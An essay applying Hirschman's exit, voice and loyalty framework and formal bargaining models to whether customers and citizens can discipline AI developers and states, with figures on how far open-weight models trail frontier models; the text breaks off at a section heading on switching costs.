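# Exit, Voice and Loyalty: Whether People Can Discipline AI Developers and States by Leaving or Protesting

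## What Hirschman meant by exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced exit, voice and loyalty in a 1970 book as a framework for explaining how people react when an organization gets worse, and whether their reaction improves it. Exit means ending one's relationship with the organization. Voice means trying to change it, from within or by public pressure. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit. Economists of the time mostly studied exit and political scientists mostly studied voice, and Hirschman thought both disciplines' accounts were incomplete. He applied the terms to firms, schools, political parties and states, so a "member" in this framework can be a customer, an employee, a shareholder or a citizen.

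Companies that develop advanced AI and governments that use it also have members in this sense. Members discipline a company or government when it changes its conduct, or refrains from misconduct, because it expects to be worse off otherwise. Whether they can do this depends on mechanisms that Hirschman described long before such AI existed.

### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman started from a puzzle he had met while studying development projects in the 1960s. The Nigerian state railways were losing freight to trucks, even peanuts, a bulky cargo grown in the north of the country some 800 miles from the ports. Rail should have had the advantage over such a distance. Local conditions helped the truckers, but they did not explain why the railway's managers failed for years to correct obvious inefficiencies while competitors took their business. According to economics textbooks, competition should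 make a lazy firm work harder.

Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), proposed that trucks were part of the reason Nigeria's railway stayed bad. Dissatisfied shippers switched to trucks and lost interest in the railway. The railway lost their money, but its managers could expect the national treasury to cover the deficit, so the loss did not frighten them. An angry public with no other way to move its goods might have frightened them, because it would, in Hirschman's phrase, "raise hell", but the people most likely to do that had switched to trucks. This is an interpretation of one case, and nobody can know how many complaints the railway would have received if there had been no trucks. But it does separate the claim that customers can go elsewhere from the claim that the organization will therefore improve, which people often treat as the same claim.

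Hirschman assumed that an organization can perform worse than it is able to. Much economic theory made little allowance for this. In the model of perfect competition, a firm loses sales because its costs have risen or tastes have changed, and if it fails, another replaces it at no great loss to anyone. Hirschman focused on "repairable lapses", declines with no deep cause that the same managers could reverse with the same staff and equipment if something made them try. An organization's slack is the gap between how well it performs and how well it could. Hirschman considered slack normal, because a society that produces more than it needs to survive can tolerate a good deal of bad management. Letting an organization die over a repairable lapse is wasteful, and hardly possible with a national railway or a state, so he asked what makes managers correct the lapse in time.

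### How exit corrects an organization

A customer exits by cancelling a subscription, an employee by resigning, an investor by selling shares and a citizen by emigrating. Much of exit's appeal is that none of them has to explain themselves or persuade anyone. Exit corrects an organization indirectly: when quality drops, some members leave, revenue falls, and managers who want to stop the losses look for the cause and fix it.

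Exit prompts an organization to improve only if the number who leave lies between two limits. For example, a newspaper might have 100,000 subscribers and editors who have grown careless. If 200 subscribers cancel, the editors can't distinguish the loss from normal turnover. If 70,000 cancel within a month, the editors notice but can no longer pay the reporters needed to improve the paper. If 8,000 cancel, the loss is large enough to worry the editors, and the other 92,000 subscribers fund the improvements. Hirschman concluded that an organization does best with a mixture of alert members, whose departure warns it of the problem, and inert ones, who stay and give it time to recover. This conflicts with the view that markets work best when every customer is vigilant.

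Exit can fail to discipline a supplier even when the right number of customers leave. Somebody else may absorb the loss, as the Nigerian treasury did. Or the rival suppliers may all be equally bad, so customers move from one to another, each supplier gains about as many as it loses, and no manager sees sales fall. Hirschman called this "competition as collusive behavior", since the suppliers end up as safe as if they had formed a cartel.

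### What voice adds and what it costs

Hirschman defined voice as any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". A customer can write to the manager, an employee can take an objection to their supervisor's boss, an investor can vote against the board, and a citizen can join a demonstration. Unlike exit, voice comes in degrees, from grumbling to rioting.

The great advantage of voice is the information it carries. Newspaper editors who lose 8,000 subscribers know that something is wrong, but they can learn from 300 angry letters that the problem is the court reporting. In a 1974 article, reprinted as Hirschman (1980), Hirschman contrasted the "rich and detailed" information in voice with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He thought the difference was greatest when suppliers, like their customers, do not really know how the job should be done.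 For instance, parents wanted day care for small children before anyone had worked out what good day care was. The carers needed above all to learn from the parents, and they learned nothing when a family quietly moved its child. By the same reasoning, Hirschman advised a patient with a vague complaint to stay with the family doctor and keep talking, whereas someone who dislikes a dentist's routine work may as well find another dentist.

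But speaking up takes time, effort and sometimes money, and an employee who does it may lose a career. The outcome is also uncertain, whereas a customer who switches gets the better product at once. And if a complaint succeeds, members who kept quiet benefit too, which creates a free-rider problem. Hirschman observed that people who look apathetic are often keenly interested but hope somebody else will do the work. Voice therefore tends to come from members who have a lot at stake and some reason to expect a hearing. For example, the buyer of a fleet of trucks will complain, while the buyer of a tube of toothpaste will just pick another brand.

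### Why the best critics leave first

When people have a good alternative, leaving is usually easier than complaining, so the option of exit weakens voice. Hirschman's best-known illustration is a state school in decline. The parents who notice the decline soonest and mind it most are the ones who would have gone to meetings, known what to ask for and pestered the head teacher. They are also the first to pay for a private school. The state school then loses its critics, and because its money comes from taxes, falling enrolment may put little pressure on it to improve.

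A price rise drives away the customers who were only just willing to buy, and who presumably cared least about the product. A fall in quality can drive away those who cared most, because they are willing to pay more for something better if it is on sale. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, they stay and the others leave. Hirschman argued that if the demanding parents have all moved their children to a private school and it begins to slip, they will stay and fight for improvement because they have nowhere better to go. The private school therefore gets better critics than a cheaper school with the same lapse.

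The evidence for this trade-off mostly supports Hirschman, though none of it is very strong. In the 1974 article he cited a study by J. S. MacDonald of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War. Provinces that sent many emigrants abroad had a low socialist vote and little labour militancy, while provinces with little emigration had high levels of both. But MacDonald attributed the contrast to land tenure and the organization of farming, so it is unclear how much of it emigration itself caused. Hirschman also cited a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, that bears more directly on the mechanism. The political scientists Orbell and Uno found that Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status in similar areas to respond to neighbourhood problems with political action. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which made it harder for Black residents to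 move.

Dowding and John (2008), in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, looked for the same pattern among users of British public services. People without an outside option complained more than people who had one, and more alert users were more likely to switch to private provision. Dowding and John claimed only "some evidence" of a trade-off, which seems right for a single round of an online survey. Educated and well-off people also complicate the pattern, because they find it easier both to leave, which favours exit, and to complain, which favours voice.

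People with no alternative may instead keep quiet, the reverse of Hirschman's pattern, because a complaint with no threat behind it seems pointless. James and John (2021), in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, test this hypothesis against his for public health services. Hirschman himself recognized that the chance to leave makes members less inclined to learn how to complain well, but also makes managers listen harder to those who do complain, since they might leave. Later theorists built formal models of when the threat of leaving matters.

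### What loyalty does

Loyalty matters because it delays exit by people who could leave. A loyal customer gives a declining brand another year, a loyal employee stays through a bad period for the sake of the work, a loyal investor holds the shares after a scandal, and a loyal citizen stays in a country that half the family has already left. While they stay, they have good reason to speak up, because they expect to live with the result. Hirschman thought that people who stay out of loyalty usually believe that they have some influence or that somebody will eventually act. In the school example, loyalty would keep the quality-sensitive parents from leaving long enough for their complaints to do some good.

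Loyalty must have a limit, because managers can safely ignore a member who would never leave, unless that member has some other power over them. Hirschman also noticed that loyalty is most useful where it looks least rational, when a close substitute is available and a small disappointment would otherwise make everyone leave. Where the alternatives are remote or terrible, people stay anyway and loyalty adds little.

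### Later amendments

Hirschman was the first to revise his own theory. In the book he had treated the effort of using voice as a burden, but the Americans who protested in 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University clearly did not see it that way. He now argued that taking part in a movement can be the next best thing to having the policy one wants, so that the effort becomes part of the reward. He expected this mainly where the public interest is at stake. A food company will lose customers if its product loses its taste, but it will face protest if the product endangers health. Shareholders behaved in a similar way. Wall Street's rule for the dissatisfied was to sell, but universities that objected to corporate conduct on pollution or racial discrimination generally kept their shares and pressed the management to change. Such enthusiasm reduces the free-rider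 problem but does not remove it, because it comes, as Hirschman described it, in explosions that nobody can plan.

Hirschman had also assumed that only loyalty made it hard to leave. But a manufacturer that has spent years teaching a supplier to make a special part cannot switch without paying to teach another, even if it feels no loyalty to the first. Partners like these have to talk, and Hirschman suggested that a merger or a marriage is a way of making the talk routine. Low turnover is therefore poor evidence of loyalty, since people may be staying because it is hard to leave.

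Hirschman's third revision considered exit and voice from the leaders' point of view. Drawing on work by the political scientist Stein Rokkan, he argued that an organization needs a minimum of exit and voice, or its leaders learn nothing about their own performance, but that too much of either makes it fall apart. For states, he proposed a theorem that a government can control only two of exit, voice and repression, though he asked readers not to make too much of it. Fidel Castro suppressed voice and wanted to limit the secret police, so he had to let hundreds of thousands of Cubans leave. Stalin shut off both exit and voice, which led to repression on a scale that Hirschman supposed even Stalin had not fully intended.

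Other scholars were meanwhile applying the three concepts to subjects ranging from trade unions to romance. Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed three decades of this work and judged the results "somewhat disappointing given the perceptiveness of the original insight". They attributed the disappointing results to the scheme being more complex than it looks, and asked researchers to distinguish the different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before running any tests.

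The political philosopher Brian Barry pointed out in a 1974 review of Hirschman's book that whether to leave or stay is a separate decision from whether to speak or keep quiet, so people need not choose between exit and voice. A minister who resigns and publishes the reasons uses both. Hirschman later accepted that exit and voice can reinforce each other, after seeing emigration set off protest in East Germany in 1989.

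Dowding and John divide voice into individual complaints, voting and campaigning, because some kinds of voice depend on collective action. A customer who complains about a faulty kettle may get a new one. A petition for cleaner streets works only if many people sign, and then everyone benefits whether they signed or not. Dowding and John also divide exit into moving house, switching to a private provider and switching between public providers. They note that people campaign to defend good services as well as to improve bad ones, so the amount of campaigning is not a reliable measure of dissatisfaction. They add that someone whose complaints have failed is more likely to leave next time, while someone who has moved twice without finding anything better may decide to stay and complain.

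The three terms also have no good place for the member who stays, says nothing and has stopped caring. In the early 1980s Caryl Rusbult and other psychologists who studied couples, and Dan Farrell, who studied jobs, added a fourth response, neglect. For example, a partner stops making an effort, or an employee comes in late and does the minimum. Loyalty in their scheme is also passive, but hopeful. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, reject the addition. They count neglect as a form of exit and hold that members who stay and accept a worse deal do so because they are powerless to do otherwise. *All powerful voice?*, which analyses workplaces, instead treats neglect as a separate response. It argues that power underlies all four responses, so studies of employee voice should routinely include the other three.

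Clark, Golder and Golder have a point, since an employee who stops trying withdraws something of value, much as one who resigns does. But neglect, unlike a resignation, has no definite date and may go unnoticed for years. Silence can also be hard to interpret. Managers sometimes treat critics as disloyal, which gives even devoted employees a reason to say nothing, so a manager may be unable to tell whether a silent employee is devoted, trapped or indifferent.

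### Four questions for any case

Hirschman's framework gives no general verdict on whether members can discipline an organization. It does tell one what to ask.

1. Can members leave, for something good enough and at a price they can bear?
2. Will the people in charge feel the loss?
3. Can members speak at a tolerable cost, and are the ones who know what is wrong still there to do it?
4. Must anyone listen?

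The fourth is easy to overlook because a shopkeeper normally has an obvious reason to act on a complaint. Elsewhere the reason has to come from something like a vote. Hirschman's example was the American Democratic Party in 1972. By the usual theory, activists far from the political centre should have been powerless because they had no other party to go to. But they worked inside the party, and delegates at its convention voted to nominate George McGovern for president.

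The shippers of northern Nigeria could leave the railway and did, but its managers could draw on the treasury, so they were hardly affected. The remaining customers were free to complain, but the most demanding ones had left, and no one at the railway had to answer the complaints.

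## How to tell whether a threat to leave will be heeded

A threat to leave influences the other side only if they believe it and would mind the loss. Hirschman knew this, but he did not work out how the two conditions combine. Clark, Golder and Golder did so by turning his framework into a mathematical game, which specifies the order of moves and what each side gets from each possible outcome. The players are a state and either a citizen or a group of citizens who already act together. The same game fits a company and its customers, or an employer and its staff.

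Clark, Golder and Golder changed Hirschman's important assumption that repairable lapses are mostly accidental. In their game, the state does the damage on purpose, for example by raising a tax or withdrawing a right, and it knows that the citizen minds. The state therefore learns nothing new from a complaint, which can only work as pressure.

### The moves and the payoffs

When the game begins, the state has already taken a benefit from the citizen. That benefit is worth 1, and every other quantity is measured relative to it. The citizen moves first and can leave, stay quietly or speak up. If the citizen speaks up, the state either returns the benefit or ignores the complaint. An ignored citizen then leaves or stays.

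The outcome depends on three numbers. The exit value, E, is what the citizen gets by leaving, where staying and accepting the loss counts as 0. Dependence, L, is what the state gains from keeping the citizen, such as taxes, votes, investment or legitimacy. The cost of voice, c, ranges from an afternoon of writing letters to a prison sentence.

| How the game ends | Citizen gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|
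| Citizen leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Citizen stays quietly | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen speaks, state returns the benefit | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen speaks, state ignores it, citizen leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Citizen speaks, state ignores it, citizen stays | −c | 1 + L |

The game is solved backward from the last move. By then, c is subtracted from the citizen's payoff whatever happens, so only E matters: an ignored citizen leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays. The state can work this out in advance. If E is 0 or less, the state ignores the complaint, because it then keeps both the benefit and the citizen and gets 1 + L, compared with L for giving in. If E is above 0, ignoring the complaint drives the citizen away and leaves the state with 1, so the state gives in only if L is above 1. The state therefore heeds voice only when the citizen has a credible exit (E above 0) and the state is dependent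 (L above 1). Clark, Golder and Golder call a state autonomous if L is 1 or less.

The citizen must also find it worthwhile to speak. Speaking successfully is worth 1 − c, so a citizen whose exit value is higher than that will leave even if the state would certainly have given in.

### Who speaks, who leaves and who keeps quiet

Suppose that E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5. The citizen has a somewhat better option elsewhere, and the state values the citizen more than the benefit it took. The state gets 1.5 by giving in and only 1 by ignoring the complaint, since the citizen would then leave. The citizen can foresee this, and so expects 0.8 from speaking, 0.3 from leaving and 0 from staying quietly. The citizen therefore speaks, and the state returns the benefit.

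If L falls to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the state would get 0.6 by giving in and 1 by letting the citizen go, so it would ignore a complaint. The citizen would get 0.1 by complaining first and then leaving, but 0.3 by leaving straight away, and so leaves without complaining.

In the final case, L returns to 1.5 and E falls to −0.2, so leaving is worse for the citizen than accepting the loss. An ignored citizen would now stay, and the state would get 2.5 by ignoring a complaint and 1.5 by giving in. Speaking would leave the citizen 0.2 worse off and achieve nothing, so the citizen stays and says nothing. The state needs this citizen exactly as much as it needed the one whose complaint it heeded, but it can do as it likes because this citizen won't leave.

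A state can also drive out people it would have listened to. Suppose leaving is worth 0.3 to the citizen (E) and the citizen's loyalty is worth 1.5 to the state (L), but repression raises the penalty for speaking (c) to 0.8. Speaking then brings the citizen only 0.2, so the citizen leaves, and the state ends up with 1 instead of 1.5. Clark, Golder and Golder use this to explain why wealthy people under repressive regimes often emigrate when they could have forced the government to back down. Hirschman's demanding parents, who left the state school, are in much the same position.

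Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave by judging whether voice is likely to work. Clark, Golder and Golder reply that he had the logic backwards, because voice works only when people can credibly threaten to leave. That is correct within their game-theoretic model, but it depends heavily on assuming that the state did the harm knowingly. A manager who would gladly fix a fault only needs to hear about it, and a customer with no alternative can report it as well as anyone else.

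### Losing the alternative and losing the organization's interest

A citizen can lose influence because E has fallen or because L has fallen. A better alternative restores that influence if E is negative and the state is dependent, but if L is below 1, it only makes leaving more pleasant. In the example where L is 0.6, the state still ignores complaints when E rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The citizen would need to become more valuable to the state or have some power that doesn't depend on being valuable, such as a right that a court will enforce.

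The same numbers can illustrate the position of someone who depends on AI, though they aren't measurements. Suppose a design firm relies on one developer's model, and the developer worsens its terms. If a rival sells a model that is nearly as good, E might be 0.3. If the rivals fall far behind, E might drop to −0.2, and the firm accepts the new terms. If instead the developer starts to earn most of its money elsewhere, L might drop from 1.5 to 0.6 while E stays the same. The firm can then still leave, but the developer won't mind. Fewer rivals lower E, while automation and other income lower L. Automation could lower L for citizens too, since states have needed them for labour, taxes and military service, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues.

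L is the member's value divided by the size of the benefit, so it also falls when there is more to take. A citizen worth 3 million to the state has an L of 1.5 if the state can seize 2 million, but only 0.6 if it can seize 5 million. The threat of exit therefore protects people better against small abuses than against large ones.

Clark, Golder and Golder use a version of the game about taxes to show that the state's patience also matters. For example, an investor might earn 100 a year, and the state might raise the tax on it from 20 to 50 per cent. If the state returns to the old rate, the investor stays and the state collects 20 every year. If it refuses, it collects 50 once and the investor moves the money elsewhere. The state gains more by refusing if it values revenue a year from now at less than 60 per cent of the same amount today. A government that expects to need its investors less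 in future has a similar reason to take the higher tax now. Investors who foresee this will not trust its promises, and Clark, Golder and Golder suggest that rulers sometimes accept democratic institutions to make such promises believable.

Market concentration can give customers' complaints more force. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) points out that a firm with few rivals can charge more, so each customer it keeps is worth more to it. In the paper's model, a customer who complains about a bad purchase expects a concession, and stops buying from the firm if none comes. The firm will concede only as much as the customer's future business is worth. Suppose the firm makes $10 on each purchase, one purchase in ten goes wrong, and the firm values each future purchase at 90 per cent of the one before. It will then concede up to about $47 to keep the customer. If competition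 cuts the profit to $2, it will concede only about $9, and a customer for whom complaining takes $20 worth of effort won't complain.

A threat to leave can fail under perfect competition, because a customer brings in no profit worth protecting, and under pure monopoly, because the firm knows that an angry customer will come "crawling back". Customers may therefore have more voice in a market with two or three suppliers than at either extreme, if the alternatives are real.

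Gans and colleagues tested the model on nearly 3.9 million tweets to or about seven large American airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. People tweeted more on days when flights from their city were late or cancelled, and the increase was larger where the airline dominated the local airport. Airlines were also more likely to answer customers from cities they dominated and customers who mentioned the frequent-flyer programme. This supports the idea that firms listen to the customers they would most regret losing. But the researchers could see only public replies, and an airline can reply politely without conceding anything. Even a dominant airline usually has some competition, so the result does not extend to a market with a single supplier.

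### Why discipline that works is hard to see

The basic game doesn't explain why a dependent state would take a benefit that it will have to return to a citizen with a credible exit. Clark, Golder and Golder added an opening move in which the state decides whether to take the benefit, and they assumed that facing a protest leaves the state worse off. If the state doesn't take the benefit, the citizen keeps it and the state gets L.

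When E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5, the state gets 1.5 by refraining from taking the benefit. If it took the benefit, the citizen would complain, and the state would have to give in and end up with 1.5 minus the cost of the protest. So it refrains. If L is 0.6 instead, the state takes the benefit, because it gets 1 when the citizen leaves and only 0.6 by refraining. If L is 1.5 but E is −0.2, the state takes the benefit and still keeps the citizen, for a total of 2.5. The citizen doesn't complain in any of the three cases, but the state treats the citizen well only in the first.

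The members with the most influence may thus be the ones who never have to use it. Clark, Golder and Golder's example is the Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Researchers who measure influence by counting protests or lobbying campaigns will miss such people and mostly find cases in which somebody misjudged the other side. Scholars of war have a similar problem. An international crisis begins only after deterrence has failed, so studying only crises makes deterrence look weaker than it is.

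An analyst can explain any silence as hidden power or as helplessness, whichever suits the argument. Clark, Golder and Golder suggest that the American government rescued banks faster than it rescued car manufacturers in 2008 partly because banks could more credibly threaten to leave. But a banking collapse also threatened the rest of the economy more directly, and the game can't separate the two explanations. A better test is to compare how an organization treats members with different alternatives, or how it treats the same members before and after an exit opens.

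East Germany in 1989 comes close to such a test. East Germans had been mostly quiet for decades, and most observers thought the regime was stable and did not need its citizens' support. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Crowds later filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government opened the Berlin Wall. Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that the regime had depended on its citizens all along and had ignored them only because they could not leave.

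The events fit the claim that exit strengthens voice, but they don't show how much of the change the open border caused. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) notes that protest was also becoming less dangerous. The Soviet Union had not intervened in Poland or Hungary earlier that year, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, publicly supported reform. The escape of so many people may also have shown those who stayed that the state was losing control.

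### Bargaining over how much to concede

The state in Clark, Golder and Golder's game returns all of the benefit or none. Gehlbach models disputes that can end somewhere in between. An organization's leaders and members divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get an exit payoff, qC, and the leaders get qL, which is what the leaders can still obtain without the members. A high qL means the leaders depend little on the members. The two payoffs add up to less than 1, so both sides can gain if the members stay.

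Members who have not organized must accept or reject whatever the leaders offer. The leaders offer qC, just enough to stop them leaving. If the members organize, at a cost of w, they can bargain and win half of the gain from staying together, which raises their share from qC to (1 + qC − qL)/2. Organizing is worthwhile if w is less than this increase, (1 − qC − qL)/2.

For example, let qL and w both be 0.2. If qC is also 0.2, unorganized members get 0.2 and organized members get 0.5, or 0.3 after subtracting w, so they organize. If qC rises to 0.5, unorganized members get 0.5 and organized members get 0.65, or 0.45 after subtracting w, so they don't organize. The better alternative leaves them better off even though they no longer organize. This largely resolves the conflict between Hirschman, who feared that easy exit would weaken voice, and later writers who saw that mobile people get better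 treatment. Easy exit makes people less likely to organize, but it strengthens those who already have.

When the leadership depends less on its members, they also become quieter, but they gain nothing from it. If qC stays at 0.2 and qL rises to 0.6, organizing would increase the members' share from 0.2 to only 0.3, so they remain unorganized and get 0.2. Gehlbach thinks something like this happened in Russia in the 1990s, when workers often accepted long pay delays without striking. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear if workers left.

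The two models disagree about members who have nowhere good to go. Gehlbach assumes that organized members can hold out for half of the gain, because leaders lose if the bargaining fails. With an exit payoff of 0 and a qL of 0.2, these members still get 0.4. Clark, Golder and Golder assume that the state can ignore such members because it knows they will stay. Neither model proves its assumption, and other political scientists argue that closed exits can strengthen voice by giving people a reason to organize.

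### Why leaders suppress voice more readily than exit

Leaders in Gehlbach's model always gain when organizing becomes harder, apart from what they spend to make it harder. If they arrest organizers or ban meetings, they are less likely to have to bargain, and they do not have to offer anything more. Real leaders also learn from complaints, which the model omits, and this gives them at least one reason to hesitate.

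Blocking exit is riskier. It lets leaders offer members less, but gives members more reason to organize. In the earlier example, qC is 0.5, qL and w are both 0.2, and the leaders keep 0.5. If they lower qC to 0.45, the members stay unorganized and the leaders keep 0.55. If they lower it to 0.3, the members organize and the leaders keep only 0.45, less than when they started. If they lower it to 0, the members still organize, but their bargaining position is so weak that the leaders keep 0.6. Making exit somewhat harder can therefore hurt the leaders even when closing it completely would benefit them.

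Real autocracies vary in this way. Miller and Peters (2020), in *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, argue that autocrats weigh several motives when choosing how freely people may leave. A ruler may prefer an open border because emigration can leave a more loyal population behind and bring in investment, trade and money sent home.

Rulers can also treat people differently, which the model rules out by making all members alike. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* describes a "targeted safety valve", in which a regime lets selected opponents emigrate legally and holds back people it wants to keep. East Germany encouraged some of its loudest critics to go to the West while it made voice riskier for everyone else. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, such a regime raises E for its critics and lowers E for the people with the highest L. The people whose departure would hurt the state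 most then cannot leave, so a high emigration rate is poor evidence that exit is disciplining the state.

### When loyalty makes members worse off

Hirschman valued loyalty for delaying exit, but Gehlbach distinguishes two kinds of loyalty with different effects. One kind makes leaving painful, like a tax on exit. The other makes people more willing to work for change, like a subsidy for voice.

Loyalty that acts as a tax on exit lowers qC, and members end up worse off even if it leads them to organize. Suppose qL and w are again 0.2. If growing attachment lowers qC from 0.5 to 0.4, unorganized members accept 0.4 instead of 0.5. Organizing then just breaks even, because it would raise their share to 0.6 but cost them the extra 0.2. If attachment lowers qC further, to 0.3, members do organize and win 0.55. That is more than the 0.5 the leaders conceded at the start, but the members keep only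 0.35 after the cost of organizing.

Loyalty that subsidizes voice can help members. If qC is 0.3 and commitment to the cause halves the cost of organizing from 0.2 to 0.1, members keep 0.45 instead of 0.35. A slightly lower cost doesn't help if members still wouldn't organize. To tell the two kinds of loyalty apart, Gehlbach suggests looking at what members get from their leaders. If loyal members get worse treatment, their loyalty is acting as a tax on exit.

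Attachment to an AI model can also make it harder for users to leave. ChatGPT users who protested when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model often felt that no other provider could replace their companion, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

### What the models leave out

Both models treat the members as one person. Clark, Golder and Golder set aside the problem of collective action, and Gehlbach assumes that people organize whenever they would gain by it. But an organization that needs its members as a group may lose little when any one of them leaves, and what each member gains by leaving may depend on how many others leave.

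*Owning What Can Quit* (2026) models this for the board of an academic journal whose members could resign and found a successor. Suppose a board has ten members, who would lose 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points by leaving. Each loses 2 points by staying. A successor needs at least five people to succeed, and would then be worth 5 points to everyone who left. If all the members expect it to succeed, the six who would lose least by leaving do so, and it succeeds. If they all expect it to fail, only one leaves, and it fails. The members and their grievances are the same in both cases, so nobody can work out the board's exit value from its members' circumstances alone.

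At one journal the editors and 58 of the 62 advisory editors left together, while at another board members resigned individually and no successor journal formed. If the model is right, an outside host can prevent the second outcome by promising in advance to support a successor however many people leave.

Speaking up can also require coordination. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models staff in Britain's National Health Service deciding whether to support a colleague's report. The report succeeds if enough of them support it. Otherwise it fails, sometimes because colleagues work against it, and staff who expect this may never report the problem.

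The basic models also assume that everyone knows everyone else's payoffs. Clark, Golder and Golder show that uncertainty can help people with no real alternative, because the state may mistake them for people who would leave. In their game, the state should give in if the chance that the citizen would really leave is greater than 1/L, which is two-thirds when L is 1.5. People with nowhere to go therefore have good reason to hide this from the state.

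People sometimes speak without result because they can't be sure whether the state is dependent. With E at 0.3 and c at 0.2, it makes sense to speak if the chance that the state is dependent is more than about 29 per cent, so many reasonable complaints will go to states that ignore them. Other citizens will leave a dependent state that would have listened, because they weren't confident enough to try, and the state will lose people it wanted to keep.

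Neither model includes people who are not members. A state that responds to its members may be meeting their demand to exploit somebody else, and Clark, Golder and Golder accept that ignoring a citizen can be the right thing to do. They cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments looked after industries with skilled, mobile people and preyed on the general population. AI could create a similar divide. If a company uses an AI system to screen job applicants, the developer may work hard to keep the company's business, but a rejected applicant has no subscription to cancel. Because the applicant was never a member, their E and L are undefined in the game rather than low.

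## Checking whether users of the best AI still have alternatives

The design firm in the earlier example lost its influence when rival models fell behind and its exit value, E, dropped below zero. Real users can estimate their own E in four steps. They count the suppliers whose models are good enough for their task, measure how much worse the next best option is than the one they use, and estimate what switching would cost. Finally, they identify who could withdraw access to each option, because two suppliers that one authority can shut off on the same day are worth little more than one.

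Suppose a law firm pays $20,000 a year for a leading model that does work worth $100,000, and the developer raises the price to $35,000. Staying would now leave the firm $65,000 ahead each year. A rival charges $10,000 but does only 90 per cent as much work, and switching would cost $12,000 in the first year. Switching would leave the firm $68,000 ahead that year, so it can credibly threaten to go. If the rival did only 80 per cent as much, switching would leave the firm $58,000 ahead, and the developer could ignore the threat. The threat stops being credible when the rival does less than 87 per cent of the work, so a modest gap between the best model and the next can determine whether the firm has a credible threat to leave.

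### Two or three developers at the top

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, two or three companies were at the frontier in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored a little lower, level with another Anthropic model, and was closer to the frontier than any Google model had been since February.

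Users who don't need the best model have more alternatives. On 1 September, the top four models on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis were all closed, so users could reach them only through a service the developer controls. The next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's continuing permission.

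Counting developers overstates how independent they are. Anthropic sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also available through Amazon's cloud. Amazon and Google also develop their own models. A shared cloud makes it easier to switch developers, because the customer keeps the same contract and much of the same software, but a customer in a dispute with the cloud company gains nothing by switching models within that cloud. Further up the supply chain, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, whoever designed them.

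Computing power is also scarce. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and developers charge for. A developer that is short of capacity can sell a departing customer's share to someone else, so it depends less on any one customer (a lower L). If many customers leave at once, its rivals may lack the capacity to serve them.

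### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter most as an alternative when the leading companies all raise prices or all impose the same restriction. Epoch AI measured how far these models lagged behind the best models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is roughly the difference between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

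The word "significantly" makes a large difference to the result. Because the scores are estimates, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if it did better in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could count as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, even though it scored 151.6 in April 2026 and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. If the researchers had required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

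Even six months may underestimate the lag. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI also warns that leading companies do not always release their best models.

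The newest figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that the models had to attack unaided. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old on the networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best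 closed models had six to seven months earlier.

None of this shows that the alternatives are disappearing. The lag that Epoch AI measured has grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while the cyber lag that AISI measured shrank from between 6 and 10 months to between 4 and 7. But the same lag leaves users further behind when progress speeds up. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models trail by about 4.4 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would make the tasks about 2.8 times as long. However, Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months,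 which would close the gap if it continued.

### What it costs to switch

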